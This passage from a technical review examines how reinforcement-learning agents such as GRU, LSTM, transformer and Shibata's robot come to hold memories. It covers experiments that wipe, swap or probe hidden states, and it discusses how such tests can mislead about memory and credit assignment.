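By the last 500 steps, the GRU agent reached 3.4 more goals (about 22%) with its memory kept than with it wiped. The weights and mazes were the same in both cases, so the gain came from what the hidden state carried between attempts. Wiping returned the network to its usual starting state from training, so an unfamiliar state is unlikely to explain the lower score.

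The increase from 17.6 to 19.1 goals is weaker evidence of learning during the test. With its memory wiped, the agent couldn't learn the maze from one attempt to the next, yet it still improved by 0.8 goals. That rise may depend on where the counting starts, since the first 500 steps always begin with a new attempt and the last 500 usually begin partway through one. Only the other 0.7 of the 1.5-goal increase might reflect memory that built up over the run. Most of the benefit of memory was already there in the first 500 steps, when the agent reached 2.7 more goals with its memory kept than with it wiped.

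The comparison also doesn't show what the network remembered. It could have been the layout of the walls, but remembering how the controls were shuffled would also save time at the start of each attempt. The agent whose memory was wiped between attempts could still remember within an attempt, so the difference doesn't measure the full value of memory. The study presents these results as descriptive, without margins of error.

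The GRU never had a second attempt in training, so reward did not directly train it to carry information between attempts in this task. The benefit must be a by-product of learning to remember within a single attempt. The learning algorithm also helped training by replaying past attempts as if the agent's goals had been places it reached, and recalculating the rewards.

Memo's results show that old memories can hurt performance. Memo almost stopped reaching goals when it kept its memory, but did as well as before when its memory was wiped. The full-history transformer declined in both cases, so accumulated memory can't fully explain its decline.

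Changing the room partway through a Key-to-Door run is the closest test here of how agents respond when an expected outcome doesn't occur. The experimenters moved the key and door every 500 steps without resetting the agents' memory. RSM reached the new door at least once in 34% of later rooms, and the other agents that remembered the old room did so in at most 15%. The version that cleared its summary every 32 steps succeeded in 72%, but not repeatedly with any reliability. Memory of the old room probably misdirected the other agents' search.

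During training, the room had always stayed the same throughout a task, so the agents had no practice in giving up an old location. The bandit agent of Wang and colleagues had trained with arms that changed, and it adjusted well. A reward input lets a network detect that something has gone wrong, but the network still has to learn how to respond.

The experimenters also replaced RSM's summary with one from an agent in a different room. On its next attempt, RSM was much more likely to go first to where the key had been in the other room. It then opened fewer doors for the rest of the task than an agent whose summary had been cleared. The 2008 robot recovered from a similar swap by going back to its switch, but this dark room had no sign or switch.

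### Agents that look again

Some recent agents look for information again, though not always because reward taught them to. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025) presents InfoSeeker, a planner based on a language model that gathers information to work out why a plan failed and then makes a new one. This behaviour depended on an explicit instruction. Instructing the model to seek information raised its success rate to 82%, whereas having it analyse the records of earlier attempts helped only slightly.

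*Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) describes training real robots to move in ways that help them see what they need for a task. It argues for judging these movements by the robot's success at the task. A reward for reducing uncertainty in general could reward a robot as much for looking at the unseen back of a shelf as for looking in a drawer that might contain the toy it is looking for.

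The closest recent case to the 2008 return is a simulation in *More Than Irrational* (2025). An agent starts in a hallway, with a room below that contains an object and two end points above. It has to go to the end point with the same object. The researchers gave agents different chances of losing their memory and examined what they learned to do:

| Chance of losing memory | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|
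| None | Looks at the object, then goes straight to the matching end point |
| 40% | Observes the object more before leaving |
| 70% | Goes back to check after apparently forgetting |
| No memory at all | Guesses without looking |

This fits the earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile, with one added condition. Going back helps only if the agent is likely to remember the answer long enough to use it, so an agent with no memory gains nothing from looking, even the first time.

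However, the researchers imposed the forgetting, and the agent went back because it had lost the information, before trying either end point. Reaching either end point ends the task, so the agent never had a chance to go back after choosing the wrong one.

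## What the experiments share, and what each kind of test can show

The main experiments differ in how much help the training gave and in how the researchers looked for memory.

| Experiment | Reward | Extra training signals | Reward an input? | Delay bridged | Runs | Main evidence for memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker (2001), corridor | 4 for the correct turn, −0.1 for a wrong turn or standing still | None | No | 50 steps in every run | 10 per length | Success with identical input at the junction |
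| Utsunomiya and Shibata (2008) | For reaching the goal the switch indicated | None | — | From switch to goal | — | Changing hidden neurons changed the robot's route |
| Samsudin and colleagues (2012) | Rewards and punishments | None | — | Across two switches | — | Hidden nodes matched the stage of the task |
| Wang and colleagues (2016), bandits | From each choice | None | Yes | Up to 100 choices | Best 5 of 100 settings | Learning with fixed weights |
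| Duan and colleagues (2016), mazes | Total over two episodes | None | Yes | From one episode to the next | Best run | Shorter routes the second time |
| Song and colleagues (2017) | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong, −1 for breaking off | None | No | 3 seconds | — | Success, and activity like that of monkey neurons |
| Miconi (2017) | One graded reward per trial | Expected reward tracked for each pair of stimuli | No | Up to 1 second | 20 | Success, and probes |
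| Liu and colleagues (2020) | 1 for the right object, −1 for a wrong one | Problem numbers, and a reward for gaining information | — | From one episode to the next | — | Success that requires reading a sign |
| Hennig and colleagues (2023) | A simulated drop of liquid | None | Yes | Up to 2.8 seconds | 12 per task | Prediction errors, and probes |
| Wijmans and colleagues (2023) | Progress towards the goal, and 2.5 for stopping there | None, but the reward uses the true floor plan | No | About 1,000 steps | — | Limits on memory, probes, and an inherited state |
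| *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), GRU agent in mazes | For each goal reached | Past attempts replayed with changed goals | Yes | From one attempt to the next | 3 | Memory kept or wiped between attempts |

In every row of the table, the current input lacks some information that affects the reward, and the network learns to remember that information without labels for what to store. Most of the networks also began with gates or feedback weights that help them hold information. Miconi's network is the closest to an exception, because the activity of its individual neurons fades quickly.

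The delays can't be ranked against each other because the tasks reward different things. The blind agent was rewarded for progress, so even a short memory was useful, whereas in Bakker's corridor a memory helps only if it lasts until the junction.

A network most needs its reward as an input when it has to react to an outcome within the same run, as in the bandit tasks. Bakker's agent could choose correctly from the sign alone, so it did not need the reward as an input.

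In most of these experiments, the evidence for memory is success at the task or information that a probe could read. Researchers changed or transferred the hidden state in only a few, including the 2008 interventions on neurons and the experiment in which a second blind agent inherited the first one's state.

### Success on a task that needs the past

If the input at the moment of choice is the same after every cue, an agent that beats the best memoryless policy must have kept information about the cue somewhere. But its success doesn't show that training created the memory.

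In *Bridging Long Time Lags by Weight Guessing and "Long Short Term Memory"*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tried guessing a network's weights at random on problems that earlier papers had used to promote new ways of training recurrent networks. These problems had labelled answers and long delays. Guessing solved them faster than the proposed methods did, which casts doubt on either the methods or the problems.

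A simple corridor has the same weakness. Take the one-unit network again, with its writing weight *u*, self-connection *w* and reading weight *v*. Suppose the agent walks forward automatically for fifty steps and then takes the turn that the network favours. It is right whenever

*u* · *v* · *w*⁵⁰ > 0.

Since 50 is even, *w*⁵⁰ is positive for any *w* except zero, so *u* and *v* only need to have the same sign. Half of all networks with random weights would therefore make the correct turn every time without training. With *w* = 0.5, less than a millionth of a billionth of the cue remains at the junction, but a computer can still use it if nothing disturbs the signal.

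A little noise would make such a network useless, so Bakker's noisy corridor is a better test. Bakker's agents also had to learn to walk to the junction. Testing untrained networks on the same task would show how much of the success comes from training.

### Comparison with a memoryless network

Comparing an agent that has memory with one that doesn't shows how much remembering the past helps on a task, but only if both have learned the task well, and recurrent networks often haven't. The LSTM agents of Ni and colleagues did worse than the best memoryless policy when the cue lay 250 steps back. In the mazes of *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, the GRU agent reached 64% of its goals at the trained length, while a transformer limited to the last 32 steps reached 74%. Yet the GRU agent did use its memory, since wiping it between attempts lowered its score.

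To test how much a task depends on memory, researchers can either train a second network without memory or remove the memory from a trained one. In a card-counting task from the same study, an agent sees 104 cards from four categories and has to say at every step how many cards of a given category have appeared. RSM, with its carried summary, answered 98.9% of the questions correctly, while a version trained without the summary answered 68.0% correctly. When the experimenters repeatedly cleared the trained agent's summary, it did much worse than 68% because it had never learned to manage without one, so clearing alone would have exaggerated how much the task depends on memory.

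With only three paired runs, all three will favour the same agent a quarter of the time even if the two agents are equally good. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* therefore calls a difference consistent only if it also exceeds a set minimum and its 95% interval excludes zero.

### Memory kept outside the network

An agent can remember a cue without using its hidden state. In a wide corridor, for example, it can store the cue in its position by keeping to the left or right wall, and a memoryless network can do this too.

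An agent's own actions can serve the same purpose. In a task called Repeat First, the agent sees a symbol at the start and has to keep naming it for up to 831 steps. Ni and colleagues estimate that the best policy needs to look back only two steps, presumably because the agent can copy its last answer. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2019 experiment in which an agent learned to measure time through patterns of actions.

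Two interventions can show where an agent in a wide corridor keeps the cue. Halfway along, the experimenters either wipe its hidden state or move it to the middle of the corridor. If it learned the task perfectly and both interventions leave its other abilities intact, the success rates should be:

| Where the agent keeps the cue | Hidden state wiped | Agent moved to the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state only | 50% | 100% |
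| Position only | 100% | 50% |
| Both, with either one sufficient | 100% | 100% |

In the last case, the experimenters would have to do both at once to reveal the memory. The agent still learned to store the cue in its own position, but that isn't evidence that its recurrent connections hold the cue.

### Reading the hidden state

A decoding probe can show that the hidden state contains some information, but not that the agent uses it. Suppose two hidden units both store the cue, as +1 for right and −1 for left, and the network turns right with probability σ(3*h*₁ + 0*h*₂), where σ is the logistic function. The agent chooses correctly about 95% of the time. A probe can read the cue perfectly from *h*₂, but setting *h*₂ to zero has no effect on the turn. Setting *h*₁ to zero reduces success to 50%.

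Information that the agent doesn't use to choose its actions may be left over from the input, or it may only improve the agent's reward predictions, as the branch position does in Shibata and Goto's network. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows what information training added, but not whether the agent uses it to choose its actions.

A probe can also miss information that the network holds. Suppose the activities of two units have the same sign after a left cue and opposite signs after a right cue, with all four combinations equally common. Neither unit's activity alone predicts the cue, and a linear regression on both explains none of the variation in it. The network could still recover the cue by multiplying the two activities.

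### Changing the hidden state

If swapping in part of the hidden state from another run makes the agent act on the swapped information, the agent must be using that part. Wiping it is less conclusive, because the network may never have been in the wiped state at that point in the task, and may treat a blank memory as if it meant something. When experimenters repeatedly cleared the summary of the trained RSM agent in the corridor, its success fell to the level of an agent that always turns the same way. Swapping avoids some of these problems and lets experimenters predict the agent's behavior more specifically, such as which wrong goal the robot should drive to.

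If a change has no effect on behaviour, the network may still have the memory, either because another copy is enough to produce the behaviour or because the memory affects only the agent's predictions.

Experimenters can also leave a memory in place and make it harder to read. A transformer gives each stored item an attention score, which determines how much that item contributes to a decision. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* subtracts a number β from the scores of the summary, which multiplies its weight relative to other items by e^−β. With β = 2, 14% of the relative weight remains. The RSM agent did worse as β increased, which is stronger evidence that it used the summary than a single result from a complete wipe. Blocking the earlier steps in the agent's short-term buffer did about as much harm, so its decisions depended on both kinds of memory.

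### Delays longer than in training

A network that has learned to hold a cue until it needs it should still succeed when the delay is longer than any in training. Cherepanov and colleagues compared a transformer and an LSTM on a corridor task, training both on recorded runs instead of by trial and error. The transformer succeeded only in corridors no longer than those it had trained on, while the LSTM managed much longer ones. But when both were trained on 300 steps, the transformer scored 100% and the LSTM 87%, and the LSTM failed to learn with 600 or 900 steps. A test using only the training lengths would have made the transformer's memory look better than the LSTM's.

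An agent can fail a longer test for reasons unrelated to memory. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, a transformer limited to the last 40 steps opened 24.1 doors per 500 steps at the length used in training, but 4.9 at the end of a run eight times as long. Each step a transformer processes is numbered, and the later numbers had never occurred in training, so the experimenters do not treat the longer run as a clean test of memory.

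Success on a longer test can also mislead, because an agent that has forgotten where the key is can search for it again if the room stays the same. A long run in such a room tests both memory and searching, so a cue that appears only once is a more direct test of memory.

### The span an agent can see and the delay it must bridge

Cherepanov and colleagues argue that a delay isn't long or short in itself. It has to be compared with the agent's context length *K*, the number of steps it can process at once. They define the delay as

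ξ = (time of the decision) − (start of the cue) − (duration of the cue) + 1.

A cue that lasts one step counts as having a duration of 0, so if it appears at step 0 and the agent needs it at step 21, ξ = 22. The agent needs only short-term memory, as defined here, if ξ is no greater than *K*, because it can still see the cue. If ξ is greater, it needs long-term memory.

In one experiment, a reward-trained transformer had to remember an object and turn towards a matching one at the end of a corridor. One version had a window of 22 steps and the other had a window of 14. Both had high success rates when the delay varied from 7 to 22 steps, but the 14-step version failed when the delay was always 22.

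A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Assume that all 16 delays from 7 to 22 are equally common, and that an agent with a window of 14 steps is always right when it can see the cue and otherwise guesses:

| Delay | Number of possible delays | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 14 steps | 8 | 100% |
| 15 to 22 steps | 8 | 50% |
| Average | 16 | 75% |

The agent has no long-term memory, even though it scores 75% in a corridor that can be 22 steps long. With a fixed delay of 22 steps, it would score 50%.

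Reporting the score for each delay separately avoids the mistake. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* similarly reports harder questions separately in its card-counting task. The version without a carried summary got 68.0% of all answers right, but only 53.8% when the relevant cards had left its buffer. The GRU agent got 93.7% of those harder questions right.

Recurrent networks process one step at a time, so under this definition *K* is 1 and any memory of an earlier step counts as long-term. Memory across Miconi's pause of a fifth of a second is then in the same category as the blind agent's memory of a thousand steps. The distinction is useful for comparing agents with windows of different lengths, but for recurrent networks the length of the delay is more informative.

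*Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025), from much of the same group, adds that studies use tasks with little overlap and often test only one kind of memory. An agent that is good at recalling an object's properties may be poor at recalling the order of events. The same problem limits comparisons here, since a network that can remember one of two signs for 50 steps may not be able to remember a floor plan.

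### Remembering a cue and learning what earned the reward

Ni and colleagues separate how far back an agent has to remember from how long a good action takes to improve its reward. They measure the second by counting the steps until the best action's total reward exceeds that of the alternatives.

In Bakker's corridor, a step back brings no immediate penalty, so the advantage of stepping forward appears only at the end. The task therefore tests memory and credit assignment together. In the passive maze of Ni and colleagues, if the junction is 50 steps away, an agent loses 1/50 of a point on each step that it is behind a steady pace. A wrong step is penalized immediately, so the credit delay is 1, even though the agent has to remember the cue for the whole walk.

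A task can also require learning from a delayed reward without requiring memory. In one of their tasks, the agent picks up a key, collects apples for immediate rewards, and finally reaches a door that it can open only with the key. Walking to the door is the right choice at the end whether or not the agent remembers the key. But to learn to pick up the key, it has to connect that action with a much later reward.

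| Task | Must remember for long? | Must assign credit over a long delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Passive maze | Yes | No |
| Key, apples and door | No | Yes |
| Bakker's corridor | Yes | Yes |

Cherepanov and colleagues deliberately treat the two as one ability, because both connect events that are far apart in time. This makes sense for testing whether a trained agent can recall a cue, but works less well for explaining why training failed. If the transformers' failure in the active maze counted as a memory failure, the obvious remedy would be a larger memory, which probably wouldn't help.

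Ni and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of memory leaves out how much information the agent has to store and how noisy its observations are. Two tasks with the same memory length can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

### "Emergence" and "checking"

Shibata uses "emergence" for abilities that a network learns without anyone specifying them, and says "functions" rather than "representations" because the network also learns the processing that produces and uses the information. In the task with the vanishing object, the network received 832 visual signals and a reward for catching the object. The agent learned to wait close to the centre, where it could react if the object changed direction. Nobody had specified that it should predict the object's path, or that predicting would help.

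One objection to the word "emerge" is that it can hide how much the designers contributed. In one task, the object sometimes changed direction out of sight during training, so the reward favoured waiting in the centre. In the switch task, the designers made memory necessary and probably chose starting weights that preserve information. Goto and Shibata go further, writing that functions "emerge purposively and harmoniously", but training strengthens whatever raises the reward, and the purpose comes from the people who designed the task.

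To show that reward produced a memory, experimenters would need to change the hidden state in the same way before and after training, and repeat this with many sets of starting weights. If swapping the hidden state redirects the agent only after training, the agent has learned to use what it stores. Testing how long untrained networks retain the cue would show whether the agent also learned to store it. The blind navigation agents come closest to this standard, because the state of an untrained network did not help a second agent. For the 2008 robot, "emergence" describes the learned connection between the signal and the goal better than it describes the ability to hold information.

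"Checking" is Shibata's word for the robot's return to the switch after an unexpected result. One reason to accept the word is that the robot goes where it can get the information it needs, and then uses it. A person who goes back to reread a road sign is checking it, even if they do so out of habit.

But the word also suggests that the robot doubts its memory, which Samsudin and colleagues' explanation does not require. The abstract of *Contextual Behaviors and Internal Representations Acquired by Reinforcement Learning* uses more careful wording for the neuron interventions, saying that the robot then behaved "as if" it had forgotten or swapped the information.

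The two meanings need different evidence. To show that the robot uses what it finds on its return, the experimenters could change the signal at the switch while the robot is away and see whether it drives to the newly indicated goal. A robot that chose between the two goals at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing this ten times in a row. The robot's recovery after its memory was swapped already suggests that it uses what it finds.

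If the robot returned more often when its memory was less reliable, that would be evidence of doubt, but Shibata's accounts include no test of this. The word "return" describes what the robot did without implying a reason for it.
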